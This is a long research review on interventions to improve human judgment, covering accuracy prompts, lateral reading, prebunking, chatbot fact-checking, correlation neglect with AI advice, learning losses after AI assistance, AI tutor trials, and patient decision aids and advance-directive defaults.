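An accuracy prompt is a reminder to consider whether something is true before sharing it, such as a request to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. It doesn't teach people how to check. The idea is that people often share posts without considering whether they are true, even though they could have spotted many of the false ones.

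In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments their group had run on accuracy prompts, with 26,863 participants in total. The prompts improved the quality of what people said they would share, mainly by making them about 10% less willing to share false headlines. Including every experiment, whatever its result, removes one source of publication bias, but all the experiments came from a single group.

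Other researchers doubted that the prompts worked on American conservatives. The two sides then tested this together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which combined 21 studies totaling 27,828 people. In all 70 versions of the analysis, prompts improved what Republicans and conservatives chose to share. For the prompt that asks people to rate a single headline, though, the size of the effect depended on party.

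Effects on real platforms are smaller. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes a trial with 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, seeing a prompt made them 2.6% less likely to share any in the next hour. On Twitter, showing three such adverts a day for over a week reduced the sharing of low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had also shared misinformation before.

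Neither result shows that any effect lasts after the adverts stop. These trials also measured sharing, and someone who believes a false story will still share it after thinking about whether it is true.

### Lessons in checking claims

Professional fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar website tend to leave it quickly and look up what others say about it. This practice, called *lateral reading*, is a good candidate for a boost because it is simple and works for any topic. It also avoids the common mistake of judging a site by how professional it looks.

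*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two ways of checking online information in a randomised trial with 2,666 adults representative of the German population. One group learned lateral reading and another learned to search for evidence about the specific claim. Both groups got slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in bad sources, while searching for the claim raised trust in good ones.

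Two weeks later, all groups had improved, including the control group, which had no lesson, and the groups no longer clearly differed. The control group may have learned something from taking the test twice. The trial gives no evidence that the lessons had a lasting benefit.

*Debunking "Fake News" on Social Media*, an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, compared fact-checks with a short media-literacy lesson. The fact-checks helped people only with the stories they corrected, while the lesson helped people distinguish true from false information more generally, and still did so two weeks later. Supporters of boosts would predict this, but the two results together suggest that the effects of a single short lesson can't be relied on to last.

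Another kind of lesson teaches people to recognise manipulation. In *psychological inoculation*, or "prebunking", they see weakened examples of common tricks, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options, before they encounter real ones. The lesson may be a text, a short video or a game in which the player spreads fake news.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell true from false information or only makes them more suspicious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that videos and games helped people tell the two apart without making them more suspicious or more gullible overall. But an earlier reanalysis of five studies found that two well-known games had only made players call more items false, whether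 or not they were. Another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments with about 30,500 people, reached a similar conclusion about inoculation and media-literacy training.

These findings are hard to reconcile, since all three analyses separate discrimination from suspicion. They differ in their statistical models and in which experiments they include, and some of the researchers behind the favourable analysis helped to develop inoculation. It seems reasonable to expect a good video to improve discrimination slightly, and to require that any new lesson be tested on true news as well as false.

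*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* provides better evidence on how long inoculation lasts, from five experiments with 11,759 people. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Reminders that helped people remember the lesson restored some of the lost effect. A month is much longer than the hour measured on Facebook, but a lesson that needs regular reminders takes continuing effort.

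No one kind of help is clearly best. One team tested nine of the best-known interventions on 33,233 Americans under the same conditions, and a wide variety of them improved people's judgments of true and false headlines.

### Asking a chatbot to check

Reading laterally takes a minute or two per claim. A chatbot with a search engine can do it in seconds, so a reader who uses one only has to decide whether to believe its conclusion.

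He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with 705 Americans. In the first of two experiments, participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines before and after asking a chatbot about each one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, with sources. One version searched only left-leaning news sites and took a left-leaning stance, while the other searched only right-leaning sites and took a right-leaning stance.

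When the chatbot was right, people trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when its politics were opposed to theirs. Politics made a difference only for true headlines from the other side, where people's trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed to be from that side.

But people also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a verdict. A chatbot therefore needs to recognize true claims as well as detect false ones, and some have done badly on true claims. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses data from an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which people judged 40 headlines with the help of ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. Of the true ones, it called 20% false and was unsure about 65%, so it confirmed only 15%. Its help did not reliably make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Newer models that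 search the web should do much better.

There is little evidence that people learn to check claims by watching a chatbot do it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they discussed real and fake news items with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21% on the items they discussed. When they judged new items without the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

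That decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone in the study used the chatbot and we cannot tell how people without it would have changed over the month. Each unaided test also had only about four new items. The study therefore does not establish that the conversations made people worse at judging what is true on their own, though it also gives no reason to think they taught a lasting skill.

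### What the person adds

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and people using AI. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, people using AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This result bears on whether users should have any say in the verdict when a chatbot is better than they are at checking claims.

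Comparing a person who has AI advice with the AI alone sets a demanding standard. Suppose a person judges 70% of claims correctly, an AI judges 80% correctly, and the person with the AI's advice gets 76%. The advice helped considerably, but the pair counts as a failure because the AI alone would have done better. The 6-point gain is what matters for deciding whether to offer advice, while the 4-point shortfall matters to someone who could delegate the decision to the AI altogether.

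When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, as with the doctors who scored lower with GPT-4's help than GPT-4 did by itself.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out the right answers. Herzog and Hertwig, who are also on this team, make the same complaint about the older experiments on human irrationality.

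Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues compared the results of those 10 with the rest. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people with AI outperformed the better of people alone or AI alone. The ranges are 95% credible intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
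| Where the AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Feedback made no clear difference when the AI did not explain its advice. Plausibly, an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

The intervals are wide, and only the group with explanations and no feedback clearly differs from zero, having done worse. The most promising figure, 0.30, rests on 24 effects. As idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) points out, none of the studies randomly gave some people feedback and others none. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks or train participants better, so the analysis can't replace an experiment that assigns feedback at random, though it is a good reason to run one.

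This result is also discouraging for news, even if it is right, because a reader who accepts a chatbot's verdict on a political story seldom learns whether the verdict was correct. She could practise on old claims that fact-checkers have already settled, as judges could practise on old cases.

### When the advice is wrong

A person who doesn't know the answer can also say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how having an AI available affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

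The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. After the first experiment, they showed participants recordings of its wrong answers instead of running it live. Stronger models also failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice and provide little evidence of how often AI gives it.

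Without money at stake, people with access to the AI answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% of those without it. In all five experiments, the share of "I don't know" answers was 6% or less with AI. Without AI, it was between 17% and 36% in four experiments and 44% in the other, where it fell to 3% with AI. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

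The third experiment to use a new design, with 843 people, shows where the extra errors came from:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without money at stake, wrong answers rose by 47 points. About 30 of those points replaced admissions of ignorance, and the other 17 replaced correct answers. People therefore answered when they should have admitted they didn't know, and also gave wrong answers to questions they could have got right by knowing or guessing.

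When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, they asked the AI for help less often and did somewhat better. But based on the average results, a person with the AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for a person without it. The results were similar in a further experiment that displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do.

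Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That doesn't quite follow, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films can reasonably accept its answer, and would do worse by saying "I don't know" every time. The experiments show how much people lose when their normal trust is misplaced, but not that people trust AI too much in general. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested what happens when the advice is usually right.

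### Counting the same evidence twice

Even accurate advice can mislead someone who doesn't realise where it came from. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a factory in her town has closed, and thinks the chances are even. She then considers two pieces of evidence:

- An eyewitness post says it has closed. She judges that such a post is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.
- She drove past yesterday and saw a full car park, which she judges four times as likely if the claim is false.

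Multiplying these gives odds of 1 × 3 × ¼ = ¾, or a 43% chance that the factory has closed, so she leans towards thinking it hasn't.

She then asks a chatbot, which searches the web, finds only the same post, and reports a 75% chance that the claim is true. That is a fair reading of the post, equivalent to odds of 3. If she treats the chatbot's answer as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 again and gets 2¼, or 69%. She now believes the claim, but she has learned nothing new, so her estimate should have stayed at 43%.

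Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and experiments without AI have found it in how people combine reports from several sources. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model of what it does to people who take advice from AI. In the group's newer version, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe someone who ignores the overlap completely by a simple rule:

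final log-odds = own log-odds + b × the AI's log-odds

The weight b measures how much she trusts the AI. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so b = 1 gives the 69% above. With b = ¼, she would put the claim's probability at just under 50% and still disbelieve it. Distrusting the AI can therefore protect people who double-count, though it also makes them waste good advice.

In the model, the effect of an AI's advice depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If she trusts the AI fully, its advice can do harm only when the overlap is more than half. At an overlap of 90%, the advice does harm if the AI has less than 80% as much evidence as she does. An AI with more evidence than that helps her even though she counts the shared evidence twice, but beyond a certain point she would do better to let it decide alone.

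WebWire's press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* says that such a team will do worse than either partner would alone, which overstates the published result. When the person ignores the overlap, the pair can do worse than the person or worse than the AI, but not worse than both.

Double counting also does little harm on average. Under the model's formula for accuracy, it makes someone who fully trusts the AI's advice at most about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than she would be without the AI. It changes her decision only in close cases like the factory, where the shared evidence points one way and her own points the other. It may distort her confidence more, since hearing the same rumour twice makes her surer of it even when her decision stays the same.

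Kong and colleagues applied the model to existing data rather than running an experiment that showed people double-counting. In the data, people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but could not determine how much of it people noticed. The overlap was also small, around 20% in maths and almost none in moral reasoning.

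The larger problem was that people trusted the AI too little, giving its advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o's advice, they reached 85% accuracy, while the model alone would have reached 88%. A simulated rule that followed GPT-4o more often in disagreements would have made up most of the difference. With a weaker model, however, the same kind of rule did worse than people, probably because people could read the AI's reasoning and reject bad answers.

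This seems to contradict the film experiments, where people trusted the AI too much. One difference is that people in these data had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. People probably also have a better idea of the answer to a school physics question than of the colour of a cartoon turtle. If the order matters, a fact-checking tool could ask readers for their own judgment first, although nobody has compared the two orders on the film questions.

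People might also learn to ask whether two sources rely on the same evidence. *Selective Information Processing*, a field experiment with the Bavarian interior ministry, is testing a short lesson on this and is due to finish at the end of December 2026. A chatbot could make this easier to check by listing its sources. The reader in the factory example would then recognise the post she had already seen.

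*Beyond AI advice* proposes instead that a person and the AI judge each claim separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The first person can't defer to the AI because she hasn't seen its answer. However, if she and the AI both relied on the same post, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This method would suit a platform that has to decide which posts to label, but it helps readers less, because they still have to decide whether to believe the label.

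## How people solve problems after an AI has helped them

A student who copies every answer from a chatbot can get full marks on her homework and still fail the exam. To find out whether an AI has taught people anything, researchers have to test them without it. They randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI, then give everyone the same problems to solve alone. Scores on these problems measure what people learned, while scores from practising with the AI also reflect its help.

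### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. PsyPost reports that it ran over four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third had a guided tutor.

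| | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No such loss |

These are relative changes, so if students without AI averaged 50 marks in the exam, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 41.

The guided tutor also resembled ChatGPT, but according to Knowledge at Wharton it included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. The hints raised practice scores more than the answers did, even though students with a reliable source of answers could have copied them all. Probably the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong, as models did in 2023, and the teachers' input kept the guided tutor accurate. If so, the tools differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers, and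 the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A current model would rarely get school maths wrong, which makes it more tempting to copy from.

The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores roughly the same as they would have been without it. It prevented harm, but this evidence gives little reason to think it taught well.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

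Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also looked at whether people keep trying. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the AI groups, GPT-5 appeared in a sidebar with the solution already loaded, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

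| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Effect on solving (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first version of Liu and colleagues' experiment exaggerates the harm. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without knowing anything about fractions. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second version instead used a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often the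 groups skipped problems was then small enough that it could be due to chance.

In the second version, people also reported how they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |

The people who ignored the AI must have been better or keener from the start, because they had almost the same experience as the control group and still beat it by 12 points. Three easy problems beforehand had not revealed this difference. The answer-seekers may likewise have started out weaker, so the scores alone don't show that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is not. Suppose the other two groups would have scored the same without the AI. In that case, the whole loss fell on the answer-seekers, who would otherwise have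 solved about 75%, and asking for answers lowered their score by about 10 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. A more ordinary explanation is that the control group had just solved a dozen fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, and the AI group had missed that practice rather than lost an ability. This explanation works less well for reading, because five extra questions can't teach anyone much. Skipped questions could account for up to 7 of the 13 points in reading, which does look like a loss of effort. However, the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and a student in an exam has much more reason to persist.

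### Learning at work

Programmers have to keep learning new tools, and an AI that writes their code could leave them with finished work they don't understand. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those who had the AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They were also not significantly faster at the task, which matters because people in many jobs would happily trade some learning for speed.

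Developers who had delegated the coding to the AI scored lowest. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. As with the fractions, people chose how to use the AI, so the developers who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

Evidence from a workplace is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. When the system went down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it. The company introduced the software in stages instead of at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But these agents might plausibly have learned more than the developers did, because each suggestion showed them what a good agent would write. They read it, decided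 whether to send it, and saw within a minute how the customer reacted. A developer who pastes in working code doesn't get this kind of outcome feedback about her own understanding.

### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

Schools and universities have tested AI tutors on a larger scale, with results ranging from clearly good to apparently harmful. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on two years in Tennessee. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu (not the Grace Liu who led the fraction experiments), Sweet and colleagues gave some University of Maryland instructors a study assistant for their courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes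 the largest trial.

| Trial | Who directed the use | How much students used it | Did it withhold answers? | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils | Teachers, in planned lessons | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | Almost always | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Pupils, in compulsory sessions | Typical pupil messaged it in 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake | Yes | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
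| Maryland, 2,379 students | Students, as they wished | About 15% ever used it | Rarely | −0.37 between sections of the same course |
| 19 universities, 7,200 students | Instructors, who designed their own tools | Varied by class | Usually until the student had tried | +0.32 |

In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers set the goal of each lesson and wrote opening prompts. Pupils then used Google's Gemini in pairs, and the class discussed what they had found. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and 2% gave a direct solution. Control classes had their usual lessons, so the trial tested the combined effect of planning, pair work and AI. Google tested its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

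Pupils who started with stronger maths skills gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting skill. By that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, roughly what pupils gained in Tennessee. The Tennessee trial was for pupils who had fallen behind, so differences in who took part may explain some of the gap between the two trials.

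Tennessee's pupils practised on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that would not give answers. Nearly all of them tried it, but only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on ready-made prompts, or replies like "idk". Oreopoulos and Low found gains about the same as those from Khan Academy without AI, and many control pupils used other practice software. So the trial is better evidence for regular practice than for or against a tutor that pupils actually talk to.

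In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor open automatically soon after the page loaded. This had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it. Automatic enrolment works for saving because workers can save without doing anything, but pupils still have to write to the tutor to have a conversation with it.

The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, points out that only 15% of students used the assistant. Many of them opened it only once. If the loss of 0.37 standard deviations had come only from the 15%, their performance would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1%.

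Something else must explain the loss. Students may have taken an official assistant as a sign that AI was acceptable and turned to other chatbots, or the 15 instructors who got it may have happened to grade more harshly. The fall across all courses was 0.29, which could still be due to chance. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university is holding off on a wider release. Given the low use, that is sensible whatever explains the grades.

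Maryland's instructors could have set the assistant to guide students towards answers, but only two had it set that way at the end of term. In the trial at 19 universities, instructors built the tools they thought their students needed, from practice tutors to role-plays with simulated clients. Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that students took without AI, so their result is the most useful of these for judging what students can still do without it. The true gain could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59.

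They credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. That may be right, but an instructor who has spent weeks building a tool may also teach with more energy, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. In *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), Jing Liu describes maths tutoring software in Arizona whose use depended on teachers assigning problems. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week with it, a far larger share than usually sticks with educational software. Those pupils also had higher scores, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

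### When withholding answers doesn't help

Two university experiments found that students can learn more with AI even when it doesn't withhold help, contrary to what the Turkish experiment suggested. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students studied a text for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read on their own. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those allowed to use ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of the essays they later wrote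 alone hardly changed.

These results are consistent with each other if the effect of an AI's help depends on whether it does the work the student is supposed to practise. A student who asks for the answer to a fraction problem skips the arithmetic that the test requires, while one who asks what a paragraph means still has to take in the explanation, and the test measures understanding of the topic. If so, an AI that explains freely could be good for a history lesson and bad for algebra homework. This is only the most plausible explanation, because no one has yet compared the two kinds of task in one experiment.

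### From a bad quarter of an hour to a lasting decline

None of these experiments shows that people who use AI for years become worse at thinking. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the sidebar disappeared and say they don't know whether the effect would last hours or days. They cite Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. Contractor and Reyes, however, found a gain that lasted a week.

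A convincing test would follow people for months and include a comparison group that never got the AI, which the Polish colonoscopy study did not have. It would also have to let people practise again without the AI before the final measurement, because someone who is back to normal after twenty fraction problems was out of practice and hadn't lost the skill. Researchers can't rely on asking people whether they have lost skills. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites evidence that people who lose skills to AI may not notice.

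### If the AI is always there

Many people will object that it doesn't matter how well students do without AI. Few adults can do long division quickly, and they don't need to, because they carry a calculator. If students will always have AI, an exam without it measures something they will never have to do.

This is a serious argument, and the Turkish figures can support it. Students did 48% better with the ordinary chatbot and 17% worse when they later worked without it. By a rough calculation, they do better overall if they have the chatbot for more than about a quarter of their problems. This assumes that the loss doesn't grow and that problems with and without the chatbot matter equally.

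Liu and colleagues answer that learning fractions is a step towards other skills. A child who never learns them will struggle with algebra, even if adults never need to subtract fractions by hand. This argument is convincing for schoolchildren, but less so for a 40-year-old accountant.

For adults, the better reply is that someone has to notice when the AI is wrong, and this may take less skill than doing the work. One of the fraction problems was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, which equals 5/16, or about 0.31. Suppose a chatbot overlooks the brackets and returns 11/24, or about 0.46. A person can catch this without working out the answer, because the part in brackets is 0.375 and multiplying it by a number less than one has to make it smaller. They need to know what brackets do and roughly how big the fractions are, but they don't need to remember how to find a common denominator.

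The same probably holds for programming. A developer can leave much of the typing to an AI if she can specify what the program should do, write a test that would expose a failure, and read the code when the test fails. Shen and Tamkin's results are worrying because their test measured how well developers understood the library, and a developer who doesn't understand it is less able to check code that uses it.

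Experiments that take the AI away are therefore a slightly wrong test for people who will always have it. A better test would have some people learn with the AI and others without it, then give it to everyone with some errors planted in its answers and compare which errors each group caught. If both groups caught the same errors, the lost skill would be harmless. The closest evidence comes from the radiologists who saw false AI suggestions, which misled the least experienced most often. This suggests that skill at the task helps people check the AI, although experienced radiologists differ from beginners in other ways.

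People may need to check AI's work less as models improve, but AI also lets them do work that they have never been able to check. In a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% described doing things with AI that had been beyond their reach. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), which reports the survey, argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Someone who could never write a database before has gained a lot and lost no skill, but she still needs another person or a good set of tests to find out whether the database is safe.

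*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* warns that companies may hire fewer junior developers and teach them less, even though senior developers learned to judge code by doing junior work. Juniors whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be due for senior work until 2030 to 2035, so the damage would take years to show. A company could detect it sooner by regularly asking its juniors to find the faults in AI-written code without help.

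## Treatment choices near the end of life

Some medical decisions have no right answer, unlike choosing a tariff or reading a mammogram, where one exists even if nobody knows it at the time. Suppose a patient with failing lungs can either go on a ventilator or have only treatment that keeps her comfortable. Doctors can estimate how long she would live either way, but which option is better depends on what she is willing to go through for more time. An AI that diagnoses better than her doctor has no advantage in this choice without information about what matters to her.

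Often the patient can no longer speak for herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many countries the person deciding for such a patient must follow *substituted judgment*, which means making the choice the patient would have made if she could.

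### Helping patients decide for themselves

A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that, at a minimum, spells out the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out how much each benefit and harm matters to her.

In a hypothetical example, of 100 similar patients who go on a ventilator, 30 return home, 20 survive but need nursing care for the rest of their lives, and 50 die in intensive care. Without the ventilator, nearly all die within days. With it, a patient who would accept lifelong nursing care has a 50% chance of an outcome she wants, while one who considers such a life worse than death has a 30% chance. Both patients need the same numbers to decide, but they could reasonably make opposite choices.

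Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 209 trials with 107,698 people in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). In the table, *decisional conflict* means uncertainty about what to choose.

| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher |
| People with an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many |
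| People whose choice matched their informed values | 1.75 times as many |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower |
| Decisional conflict from unclear values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower |
| People who left the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |

These are good results for something that adds about a minute and a half to a consultation. The evidence is strongest for knowledge. The figure for choices that match people's values comes from only 21 trials, and Cochrane has moderate confidence in it. Better knowledge alone can also produce a gain in trials that count a choice as a match only if the person was well informed.

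The most common decisions in these trials were about heart treatment and cancer screening. *Measuring decision aid effectiveness for end-of-life care* reviewed the trials closest to the ventilator decision. Knowledge improved in 9 of the 10 studies that measured it quantitatively, and decisional conflict fell in 10 of 13. These counts do not show how large the benefits were.

More thought may not change what people choose. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers made some seriously ill hospital patients answer by intuition and encouraged others to deliberate. Both groups expressed similar preferences about life support in four scenarios. The trial tested deliberation rather than a full decision aid, so better information might still have changed their preferences.

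### Writing the choice down in advance

An *advance directive* is a document that takes effect if the patient can no longer decide. It usually has two parts. In a *living will* she states which treatments she would want, and in a *durable power of attorney for health care* she names someone to decide for her.

Most people never write an advance directive, partly because it takes effort. In Pennsylvania, for example, the patient needs two witnesses or a notary. Scott Halpern, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran two trials there with seriously ill patients who had agreed to complete a directive. In the smaller trial, a nurse phoned people up to three times to remind them, and 28% still did not return the form. In the larger trial, 46% did not return a valid form.

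A completed advance directive may not help if it is many years old, doesn't cover what has happened, or isn't found by the doctor. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, a survey of dialysis patients, found that most of those who later died had received fairly intensive care near the end, whether or not they had said they would value comfort more than living longer.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Some older American studies had more favourable results, but they did not randomise participants. People who write advance directives may also talk more to their families and doctors, which could explain why they more often get the care they want.

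### Preset choices in a directive

Halpern's trials tested whether the design of the form affects what patients ask for. In the smaller trial, reported in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave each of 132 patients with incurable chest diseases one of three legally valid directives. One form had an X already marking care aimed at comfort, another had an X marking care aimed at extending life, and the third had no preset choice. Patients could change a preset choice by crossing it out and initialling another.

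The larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three designs with patients from 20 clinics. The table gives the share of completed forms on which patients chose comfort.

| Preset choice | Smaller trial (94 forms) | Larger trial (264 forms) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% |

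After the patients in the smaller trial returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained the defaults, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 did. One of them changed only the person who would decide for him, and the other never sent in a new form, so nobody changed their choices about care.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care and construct them when asked. This makes sense because people rarely face the decision and get almost no feedback on it.

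The figures suggest that this is true of a minority. If the groups were otherwise alike and nobody chose an option just to defy the form, then 43% of patients in the smaller trial would have chosen comfort on any of the forms, 23% would not have chosen it on any, and the other 34% went along with the default. In the larger trial, 26% went along with it. Most patients therefore had a preference firm enough that the default did not change their choice.

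*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a trial with Chinese cancer patients in which making comfort-oriented care the default doubled the share who chose it, from 16.3% to 32.6%. Still, about two thirds of the patients given this default did not keep it.

The phone call is harder to interpret. Halpern and colleagues think patients were content with the guidance. But patients who changed their minds had to complete a new directive, so they could have kept their answers out of inertia, as people do with expensive tariffs. A better test would be to send everyone a blank form after the call and see whether they gave the same answers.

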